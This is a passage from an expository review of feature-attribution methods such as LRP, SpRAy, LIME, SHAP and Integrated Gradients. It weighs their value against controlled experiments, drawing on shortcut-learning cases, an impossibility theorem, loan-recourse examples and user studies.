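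Both sides can cite this case. Deleting and pasting the tag was a controlled experiment, and it showed that the classifier relied on the tag. Defenders of feature attribution reply that nobody would have known to run that experiment without the attribution map. Lapuschkin and colleagues go further and treat the long delay in finding the tag as clear evidence that analysing models by observing them "does not work". That goes too far, since benchmark users mostly compare accuracy scores instead of running experiments. Still, an experimenter studying the horse classifier would probably have varied the animal's pose and background long before thinking of a tag in the corner.

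Lapuschkin and colleagues also describe a case in which comparing the classifiers' behaviour misled them and attribution maps helped. They sorted the horse pictures by various features and compared recall, and both classifiers seemed to do better when a picture contained a show-jumping hurdle. But the network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse head-on in mid-jump, so the network was probably responding to the pose. They conclude that such comparisons can verify a cue that somebody has already identified but may fail to identify one. However, they only sorted existing pictures. A controlled experiment could have edited out the hurdle, left the horse unchanged and shown whether the hurdle or the pose mattered, without a map.

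### Searching a whole dataset

Reading maps one by one is slow, as Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge, so they automated part of the work. Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, looks for groups of similar maps. It computes an LRP map for every picture in a class, shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid, and links it to the maps most like it. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if not, let $W$ be the matrix of these values, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The method then calculates the eigenvalues of

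$$L = D - W$$

or, in practice, of a rescaled version. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups overlap a little, so the researcher looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, and then inspects the corresponding groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy sorted the attribution maps for horse images into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles with other riding equipment. Clustering the photographs themselves produced only one group, so the four groups reflected what the classifier responded to, not how the pictures looked.

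SpRAy also found a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers padded the others by copying their edge pixels. In aeroplane photographs, this often produced plain blue strips. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted these strips, a pattern Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

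Lapuschkin and colleagues then hypothesised that the network had learned to expect plain borders around aeroplanes, and tested this by making the pictures square in other ways. Random noise in the strips lowered the average "aeroplane" score the most. Sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour did. In pictures without any aeroplane, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score. Taylor and Taylor ask for this kind of experiment, and its results could have contradicted the hypothesis. The conclusion it supports is limited, because Lapuschkin and colleagues do not think the network relied mainly on the borders to recognise aeroplanes.

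Such searches are practical because LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model. LIME takes longer. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one by an image network. People can also use the results quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's word scores for the newsgroup classifier to crowd workers with no training in machine learning, who marked words that seemed irrelevant to Christianity or atheism. Each series of three rounds of deleting words and retraining took participants about 11 minutes in total. The resulting classifiers did better on a separate collection of web pages than the original, which had scored only 57%.

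Taylor and Taylor would rather see scientists try to refute a few chosen hypotheses than generate many automatically, because a long list gives the observer great freedom in interpretation. SpRAy also leaves a person to decide what each group means, and it can miss the groups that matter. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried it on classifiers with strong shortcuts and few training pictures. They report that it worked poorly when the features were complex or when pictures that broke the pattern were very rare. The copyright tag was a favourable case because it was small, nearly identical across pictures and usually in the same place. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the horse analysis with freely available tools, which makes the search easier to repeat but does not show how well it works on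 less obvious cues.

### Explaining one decision

Someone refused a loan wants to know why her own application failed, and a description of how the model treats applicants in general may not tell her. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, which helps the doctor judge whether to trust it. A model's general tendencies may not explain a single case because a complex model can use different features for different cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention a network that recognises one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails.

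An experimenter can also study one case, for instance by raising the applicant's stated income and running the application again. Covert and colleagues agree that this kind of counterfactual is easy to understand. They argue that showing how much each feature matters would take many counterfactuals, while SHAP condenses the results of many removals into one list. But they cite a user study in which people found SHAP's charts harder to understand than simpler explanations.

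A more serious difficulty is that the scores depend on how the software removes a feature. Covert and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict, from 12 facts about a person, whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They used 30 combinations of removal and scoring rules to explain its predictions for 256 people. Replacing a removed fact with a fixed default, or with a value drawn evenly from its whole range, gave very different scores from replacements that followed the data more closely. A bank could therefore give an applicant different reasons for the same decision after changing only its explanation software. The scores also might not show what would happen if the applicant earned more, given the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues on complete and linear methods.

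### More realistic replacements

Defenders have answered the complaint about unnatural inputs by making the altered inputs more natural. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) replaces the usual grey boxes and blurs with inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to test attribution maps. The test removes 10% to 50% of the pixels and fills the space with content that fits the classifier's second-ranked class. Beyond 50%, the generator often just adds another object to the picture.

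Inpainting can also fail by putting back what the researcher tried to remove. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) found that LaMa, an inpainting model, can reconstruct a hidden object from traces around the edge of the gap. The classifier's score would then barely change, and the object would seem unimportant even if the classifier relied on it. Widening the gap hides the traces. In the paper's examples, widening the gap and using another inpainting method made the classifier's confidence drop significantly.

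A deeper problem is that realistic replacements can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and suppose that the value of an applicant's house always rises and falls exactly with income. One applicant is 2 units below average on both, so the model's output is 2 below average. If SHAP fills in missing values realistically, the house value reveals the income:

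$$v(\{\text{house}\}) = v(\{\text{income}\}) = v(\{\text{house},\text{income}\}) = -2$$

Averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of −1. If SHAP instead fills in the income without regard to the house, $v(\{\text{house}\})$ is 0, so the house scores 0 and the income scores −2.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that dropping a feature means intervening on a program's inputs, so the replacement values need not reflect which values usually occur together in the world. Covert and colleagues favour realistic replacements for learning how much information each feature carries, but they concede that other approaches may be preferable for learning how the model calculates its answer. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses knowledge of how the features affect one another to separate direct from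 indirect effects.

Experimenters face the same choice. To learn which of two cues a model uses when they always occur together, experimenters have to separate them, and the result will look odd. The picture of a sports car with a horse website's tag was not typical, but it was a good test. Unnatural inputs are acceptable for finding out which cue the model's calculation uses, but they are a poor guide to how the model will behave on the pictures it normally receives.

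### Scores for concepts

Even with realistic replacements, a viewer who sees a highlighted head has to guess which of its properties matters. One way to address this is Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation, which separated the woodpecker's "red spot" from its "black eyes". Another is the concept activation vector, a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept chosen by a person. Researchers can measure how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction. Choosing the concept beforehand is close to stating a hypothesis, but it leaves researchers less free to discover unexpected cues.

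Delzer and Bender provide some evidence that explanations of these kinds are useful. They compared ways to stop image classifiers from relying on shortcuts and found that explanation-based methods generally did better than the others. Two of the explanation-based methods suppress or penalise the direction that corresponds to the unwanted cue. The most consistently effective one, though, generates counterfactuals, pictures with small changes that would flip the classifier's answer, and adds them to the training data, which is closer to a controlled experiment than to a heat map.

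Ribeiro and colleagues have evidence that explanations can also correct the expectations viewers project onto a map. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. Snow is also an easy cue to recognise once a map highlights it, unlike the colour or shape of a stripe.

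### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Evidence could settle much of the dispute over feature attribution. Studies could test whether changing a high-scoring feature changes the output, and whether users can predict the direction of the change. They could also test whether attribution maps differ between a model that relies on a shortcut and one that doesn't. Other useful measures are how often maps lead researchers to a cue they would otherwise have missed, and how many of those cues experiments confirm.

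The two sides also disagree about how much a model's behaviour can reveal. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that without explanations of a model's decisions we can "merely monitor behavior" and cannot reason about what the model has learned internally. Taylor and Taylor expect well-designed behavioural experiments to support that kind of reasoning.

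## Whether attribution scores predict how a model responds to changed inputs

People tend to read an attribution score as a prediction of how the model will respond if an input changes. An applicant who learns that her income counted heavily against her, for example, expects a raise to help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in the worst case, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other complete and linear method do no better than random guessing at such predictions. With real models, attribution scores have often predicted behaviour better than chance, but the margin varies a lot from task to task.

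### One score, two opposite answers

Take two models with a single feature $x$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. One is $f(x) = x$. The other, $g$, rises at slope 4 until $x = 0.5$ and then falls at slope 2:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A complete method's scores must add up to this difference, so $x$, the only feature, scores 1 in both. Integrated Gradients, for instance, averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input. The slope of $g$ is 4 on half of that path and −2 on the other half, so its average is 1, the same as the constant slope of $f$.

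When $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the output of $f$ rises to 1.1 and the output of $g$ falls to 0.8. A user who took the score of 1 to mean that increasing $x$ raises the output would be right about $f$ but wrong about $g$. The score doesn't show this difference because it covers only the change in $x$ from 0 to 1. Running each model once more, at $x = 1.1$, shows which way its output moves.

### Why the scores can do no better than guessing

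Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test, a procedure for deciding between two claims from limited evidence. Suppose the question is whether a small increase in feature $j$ raises the output. The right answer is "yes" for some set of possible models, $F_1$, and "no" for another set, $F_0$. The user knows only the scores $\phi(f,x)$ and follows some rule $h$, which turns the scores into a probability of answering "yes". Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the chance of a correct "no", each for the least favourable model the user could face:

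$$\text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f,x)), \qquad \text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in F_0} \big(1 - h(\phi(f,x))\big)$$

Someone who ignores the scores and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These sum to 1, as they do for anyone who guesses at a fixed rate, whereas a perfect test would reach 2. The theorem states that for complete and linear methods

$$\text{Sens}(h) + \text{Spec}(h) \le 1$$

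whatever rule the user adopts.

The result requires two assumptions. First, the possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently farther away. Piecewise linear functions with only a few pieces, like $g$, are flexible enough, and ordinary neural networks can represent them. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It usually does, since a black image or an average applicant is far from most inputs.

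The proof generalises the trick with $g$. For models whose features do not interact, completeness and linearity fix each score at $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f_j(X_j)$, the feature's output minus its average over the baseline. We can choose any behaviour for $f_j$ near the input, rising or falling, and any target score $s$. This leaves $f_j$ unconstrained farther from the input, so we can raise or lower it there until its baseline average equals $f_j(x_j) - s$, which makes the score $s$.

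Doing this twice gives a rising model and a falling model with identical scores. Because the rule $h$ receives the same scores in both cases, it returns "yes" with the same probability $p$. Its sensitivity is at most $p$, because the model might be the rising one, and its specificity is at most $1-p$, because the model might be the falling one. Sensitivity and specificity therefore sum to at most 1.

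The size of a feature's attribution score does not help predict how the output will respond when that feature changes. If the feature with the highest score increases slightly, the output could rise, fall or stay the same. This is also true of a feature with a score of zero.

### Scores that hide how features combine

Each model in a second pair takes two features, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. One model multiplies the features and the other averages them. In the first model, changing one feature from 0 to 1 leaves the product at 0, and then changing the other raises it to 1. SHAP therefore assigns the full increase to whichever feature changes second, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5. In the second model, each feature adds 0.5 in either order, so the SHAP scores are the same. Integrated Gradients also gives each feature 0.5 in both models.

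A two-by-two experiment, which runs the model on every combination of the two values, separates them:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1 x_2$ | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP scores | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is how much more the features do together than separately:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

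Removing one feature reduces the product's output to zero but only halves the average's. SHAP computes its scores from the same four outputs, so the experiment requires no additional model outputs here, and it keeps information that SHAP loses by averaging.

Attribution scores are more misleading for an "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and so outputs 0 at $(1,1)$. There, the feature that SHAP reveals first raises the output to 1 and the second returns it to 0, so each feature's score averages zero over both orders. A model that ignored both features would get the same scores, but changing either input flips the XOR model's output.

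In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) applied 14 attribution methods to networks trained on 21 small datasets. They built the datasets from the rules AND, OR and XOR, which told them which inputs each answer required, and added inputs that didn't affect the answer. Among networks with perfect accuracy, they counted how often a required input scored below an irrelevant one. Integrated Gradients did best but still made this mistake in about 26% of cases, averaged over the classes. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation made it in 53%. No method consistently captured all the necessary information, and rules with XOR were the hardest.

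Schwenke and Atzmueller also built simple classifiers from the scores to test how well they could reproduce the networks' answers. Averaged over the datasets, the best classifier built from scores for single inputs was right 69% of the time, and the best one built from scores for pairs of inputs was right 76% of the time. They expect XOR to be rare in pictures and text, where the presence of a dog, for example, does not rule out a cat. If they are right, these averages understate how well the scores would do on many real tasks.

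### How typical the worst case is

The theorem allows any model that the class contains, and nobody trains a model in order to trip up its users. If a model is close to a weighted sum, its scores do carry information about small changes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give a bound that makes this precise. They consider methods that are complete and linear, that give zero to features a model never uses, and whose scores do not jump when the model changes slightly. With features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a smooth model, the scores satisfy

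$$\phi(x,f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \lVert r \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2} L_x\, d\, M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $x'$ is the baseline. $M$ measures how sharply the model curves, $d$ is the number of features, and $L_x$ is how strongly the scores can react to a change in the model. For a linear model $M$ is zero, so dividing a score by the distance from the baseline gives the slope. The function $g$ causes trouble because of its sharp bend.

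This error bound might be tight enough to rely on for a lender's model with a dozen features and low curvature. For a model that takes a photograph of 150,528 numbers, the bound is too loose to be useful unless the curvature is tiny, though the actual error could still be much smaller than the bound.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained models to see whether the problem appears in practice. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little or no better than guessing, so the failure the theorem describes is not limited to contrived functions. Their paper also analyses the average case, which requires an assumption about how common each kind of model is. The average matters more than the worst case to a user who makes many predictions, but few users could say which kinds of model they are likely to encounter.

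The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. At $x = 1$ the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, so it correctly predicts which output will rise if the change is small enough. Newer, more principled methods can fail at this, even though plain gradients are cruder. If the slope is $s$ and the curvature never exceeds $M$, the gradient has the right sign for any change smaller than $2|s|/M$. That may be far too small for a loan applicant who wants to know the effect of earning another $5,000 a year.

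A user can also make the complete methods predict the response correctly by changing the baseline from 0 to 1.1. The score is then $f(1) - f(1.1) = -0.1$ for one model and $g(1) - g(1.1) = 0.2$ for the other, which correctly shows that moving the input from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The score predicts the response because the user chose the baseline to match the change being tested, so the calculation is the same subtraction that an experimenter would do.

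### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs changed to answer it. They show that this simple approach, which follows the logic of a controlled experiment, can outperform more complex attribution methods.

Someone refused a loan may want *recourse*, a change she could make that would get her approved. American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that companies typically list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores as these reasons. It calls them "reasons without recourse" when changing the listed features would not lead to approval.

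One of their illustrations has 160 applicants and a model that approves only people who are under 60 and have savings of at least 60,000. It approves 40 of them, or 25%, so the average output is 0.25. For an older applicant with low savings, revealing either her age or her savings lowers the output from 0.25 to 0, and revealing the other then changes nothing. SHAP therefore gives each a score of −0.125. A rejection letter based on these scores would attribute half of the decision to her savings, although the model would still reject her however much she saved.

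Cheon and colleagues propose to score a feature by the share of feasible changes to it that would win approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \mid a \in A_j(x)\big)$$

Here $A_j(x)$ contains the changes a person could make to feature $j$, together with their side effects, such as growing older while building up an account history. In another example from the paper, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

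For one person refused by a model trained on real credit data, SHAP highlighted four features, none of which could have changed the decision on its own. Some, like age, were beyond the person's control, and others, like the share of available credit in use, made no difference at any value. The responsiveness scores identified the only two features that could have changed the decision on their own, monthly income and multiple credit lines.

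The output is one number per feature, as with SHAP, but each number summarises experiments on this applicant's file. She cannot learn from these numbers how large a raise she needs, and somebody has to specify which changes are feasible. If every feature scores zero, either nothing will help or she must change two features at once.

Experiments that change several features together quickly require many queries. With two values per feature, there are four combinations for two features, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for 20. Running a thousand queries is practical for a small credit model, but testing every combination of pixel values in a photograph is not.

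The number of queries needed depends on the question. Finding out whether *any* combination of changes would help may require a huge search. Estimating what *share* of random changes would help takes far fewer queries, because 100 random trials give a standard error of at most five percentage points however many features there are. An experimenter can also treat a whole watermark as one factor instead of thousands of pixels. The experimenter has to choose the question before querying, so a map of scores for every pixel is useful to someone who does not yet have one.

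When a bank retrains its model, two features that carry almost the same information can swap roles, so that equally accurate models rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores sum to the output. The proposed remedy is to average scores over an ensemble of models and allow ties. This makes the ranking more stable, but an applicant who was refused wants an explanation of the specific model that made the decision.

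### Tests on question answering

Proofs about possible models do not establish how well attribution scores work on a particular real model. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested this on RoBERTa, which they had trained to answer questions about short passages. RoBERTa is now an old language model and very small by current standards.

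A model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in each film's description, which suggests that the model had compared the two. Ye and colleagues then replaced "documentary" with "romance" in one or both descriptions. The model still answered "yes" every time, so it was not comparing the films.

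They repeated this with 50 yes-or-no questions. For each, they wrote four versions of the passage, giving the two things compared different combinations of properties, and recorded whether the model ever changed its answer. They then tried to predict this from the scores for the original passage alone, predicting a change if the scores of the relevant words added up to more than a threshold.

Always predicting the more common outcome was correct for 52% of the questions, and predicting from the model's confidence was correct for 64%. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients each reached 72%. Ye and colleagues' own method, which scores pairs of words by how the model's attention links them, did best, at 84%. Pair scores may have done better because answering such a question requires relating words in the passage to words in the question.

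These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold for each method that gave the best accuracy on the same questions. The gap between 64% and 72% is also only four of the 50 questions. But the scores also helped in two other settings. One used questions that require two steps of reasoning, such as finding out who someone's father is and then what award he won. The researchers inserted a sentence that answered only part of the question and tried to predict whether it would mislead the model. SHAP was right 76% of the time and the new method 78%, compared with 56% for always guessing the more common outcome.

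The other setting had 276 passages with distracting sentences from an earlier study, which makes its figures more reliable. LIME correctly predicted whether the model would resist the distraction in 68% of cases and the new method in 70%, compared with 58% for the model's confidence.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two methods that the theorem covers, did predict behaviour better than chance on a real model. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that such success is not guaranteed. Ye and colleagues also found a behaviour that none of the scores could indicate. Rearranging the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, probably because answers in the training data tended to appear in early paragraphs. Scores for individual words cannot represent an effect of paragraph order, but an experimenter who thinks of shuffling the paragraphs will find it.

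### Whether maps help people predict a model

These tests used a fixed formula to turn attribution scores into predictions, whereas people have to make predictions by looking at the scores. Researchers distinguish *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input, from *counterfactual simulation*, in which the person sees an input with its output and explanation and predicts what the model will do when that input changes.

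Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran an experiment with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. While studying, some people saw attribution maps, some saw no maps, and others saw sham maps that marked visually striking areas without reference to the classifier. Nobody saw maps while predicting, so the maps could help only by teaching people something general about the classifier.

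The results differed sharply across three tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round. Participants found Grad-CAM useful for one task. Grad-CAM calculates its map from activity deep inside the network, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture.

| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
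| No map | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Sham map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

The husky-and-wolf classifier relied on the background, as in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues. This experiment added the comparison group that study lacked, and it confirms that maps can help people discover such a cue. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant advantage for the huskies and wolves across the three rounds. Plain gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so for the leaves, which non-experts find hard to tell apart. No method helped significantly for the foxes.

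Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox maps failed because they showed which parts of the image the classifier used, but not what it used in those parts. The highlighted parts of the two foxes look much alike. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more similar. Three tasks provide only suggestive evidence, but the pattern is consistent with the difficulty of using maps to separate the colour of a woodpecker's stripe from its shape.

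They also compared the results with a standard automatic test, which deletes the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Methods that did well on this test were among the least useful to people. A map can therefore identify pixels whose removal lowers the classifier's score but give people little help in predicting what the classifier will do with another picture.

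Another early study, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), addressed a related but different question. In it, 796 people compared two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and tried to pick the more accurate one. People who saw SHAP scores were right 61.6% of the time, and people who saw random numbers presented as scores were right 54.8% of the time. On the version of the data with more features, people who saw SHAP scores were right 69.5% of the time. Those who saw random scores were still right 60.2% of the time, perhaps because they relied on the prediction errors shown on the screen. Without this placebo group, the SHAP result would have looked much more impressive than it was.

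Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's labels for photographs were correct. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people who saw the classifier's confidence were right about 85% of the time, and adding heat maps raised this to as much as 89%. But maps from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier worked about as well. On a harder set that mixed ordinary and manipulated photographs of dog breeds, people did worse with one kind of attribution map (57%) than with the confidence alone (62%).

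All these results are several years old and come from older models. More recently, researchers have tried to separate the quality of the scores from people's ability to use them. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that the best kind of score depends on the task. Robust scores, which change little when the input changes slightly, were best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, where people multiplied each feature by its score and added up the results, faithful scores and sparse ones (with few features to add up) worked equally well, but the sparse ones were better under time pressure.

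*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the correctness of artificial heat maps for a time-series classifier. People predicted the classifier's behaviour less accurately when the maps were moderately wrong, but making the maps worse had little further effect. Even fully correct maps did not ensure good predictions, so better attribution methods would solve only part of the problem, at least for this kind of map and task.

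*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares attribution scores put into words with the reasons a language model gives for its own answers. It uses counterfactual simulation, in which an explanation is used to predict how the model will respond to a changed input. This tests what users want from an explanation more directly than asking whether they find it convincing, because the prediction can be checked against the model's actual response.

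## Whether attribution maps reveal shortcuts

The husky-and-wolf experiment showed that maps can help people find a shortcut when a model relies on one. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether it does, and can only tell from the maps if they look different for models that rely on a shortcut and models that don't. Clark and colleagues tested this with their stamped photographs of cats and dogs, and the maps looked much the same.

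### One watermark and three classifiers

Clark and colleagues trained the same kind of small network on three sets of images. The watermark appeared mostly on dogs in the skewed model's training images, equally often on both animals in the balanced model's, and never in the clean model's. The researchers then added the watermark to a copy of every clean test picture and made attribution maps of each model's output for both versions. For the maps, they used Integrated Gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from gradients, and deconvolution, which runs the network's layers in reverse.

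To measure how strongly a map highlights the mark, they divided the average score inside the mark by the average score of the whole picture:

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

$a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $W$ is the set of 1,983 pixels in the mark, and $D$ is the total of 16,384 pixels. A value of 1 means the mark gets no more importance than the rest of the picture. The vertical bars mean that evidence for and against "dog" counts equally.

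A high value could have several causes, and each predicts a different pattern across the three models.

| What drives the scores | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Informativeness: the model learned that the mark predicts the animal | Skewed model well above the other two, even on unstamped pictures |
| Suppression: the model uses the mark to clean up the picture | Balanced model well above the clean model, and perhaps slightly below the skewed one |
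| Novelty: the model has never seen such a mark | Clean model high, and only on stamped pictures |
| Salience: the mark is bright and has sharp edges | All models high on stamped pictures, with little difference between them |
| Something else, or a mixture | Any other pattern |

The mark always appeared in the same place, so for the skewed model, an empty spot there was as good a sign of "cat" as the mark was of "dog". This is why the first row covers unstamped pictures.

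### How a feature that predicts nothing can earn a high score

A suppressor is unrelated to the answer but helps the model read a feature that is related to it. Imagine pictures with two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 2. Pixel 1 lies on the animal and has brightness 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. Pixel 2 lies on a black background. A watermark, which is equally common on both animals, adds 1 to both pixels. Pixel 1 alone is now ambiguous, because a brightness of 1 could mean an unstamped dog or a stamped cat. Subtracting pixel 2 solves the problem:

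$$f = x_1 - x_2$$

This model outputs 1 for every dog and 0 for every cat, stamped or not. For a stamped dog, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives pixel 1 a score of 2 and pixel 2 a score of −1. Pixel 2 gets a substantial score even though its brightness is unrelated to whether the animal is a dog or a cat.

A model that uses only the shortcut, $g = x_2$, has a score of +1 for pixel 2, the background pixel containing the mark. If a researcher takes absolute values, this pixel appears equally important to both models. An experiment can distinguish them by removing the mark from the whole picture, which leaves the output of $f$ at 1 but lowers the output of $g$ from 1 to 0. The experiment has to remove the mark completely, because blacking out pixel 2 alone raises $f$ to 2, which a researcher could mistake for reliance on the mark.

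The distinction matters when repairing a model. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a model that only subtracts the watermark could make it less accurate, since its use of the mark does no harm. They add that a model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend might use race only to remove the influence of race from its other inputs, and an attribution method could still give race a high score.

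### What the maps showed

The table gives the relative importance of the mark in stamped pictures, averaged over cats and dogs. The last row shows the result for a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that uses no information from any of the models.

| Method | Skewed model | Balanced model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
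| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On unstamped pictures, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and model. Whether a picture had a mark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance across the three models, while whether the model had trained on skewed or balanced pictures explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on salience.

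Changing the test pictures had clearly separated the same models, lowering AUROC by 13 points for the skewed model and hardly at all for the balanced one. A developer who looked only at the maps would have suspected all three models of using the shortcut, when only one did.

The figure of 2% to 3% slightly understates how much the maps reflected the difference in training, because it pools stamped and unstamped pictures, and the mark itself causes most of the variation in that pool. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among stamped pictures alone, whether training was skewed or balanced explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. All five methods gave the mark more importance in the skewed model than in the balanced one, and with 1,440 test pictures the difference is far too consistent to be chance. But the difference is useful only to someone who has both models, because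 a developer who gets a value of 1.8 from a single model cannot tell whether a balanced version would have scored 1.7.

### Brightness instead of meaning

The watermark brightened the picture and added sharp edges. To find out whether the brightness or the edges caused the high attribution scores, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest, and retrained the models. The pictures contained the same information as before, and the AUROC figures hardly changed.

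The maps changed a great deal. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned *less* importance to the watermark area in stamped pictures than in unstamped ones. Integrated Gradients did the same for the skewed and balanced models but showed no clear shift for the clean model. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned extra importance to the mark, as the edge detector did.

The formulas explain much of this. Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's score by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which is zero here, so bright pixels can get high scores under the usual encoding but not under the reversed one. In the two-pixel example, reversing the encoding turns the stamped dog's values into 0 and 1. The animal's pixel then scores 0, and the suppressor's score changes from −1 to +1, although the model still computes the same answer from the same picture. Keeping the signs would therefore not have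 reliably distinguished a suppressor from a shortcut.

A further experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. The models received hue, lightness and saturation as separate input channels. For one model, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. That model's AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer correlated with class, while the balanced model stayed at 0.89. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whichever model they explained.

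Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the model that had learned to use lightness as a cue. A shortcut detector should behave this way, but deconvolution did not do so with the watermark, and a user cannot know in advance which kind of cue it will handle well.

### Whether the maps were wrong about the models

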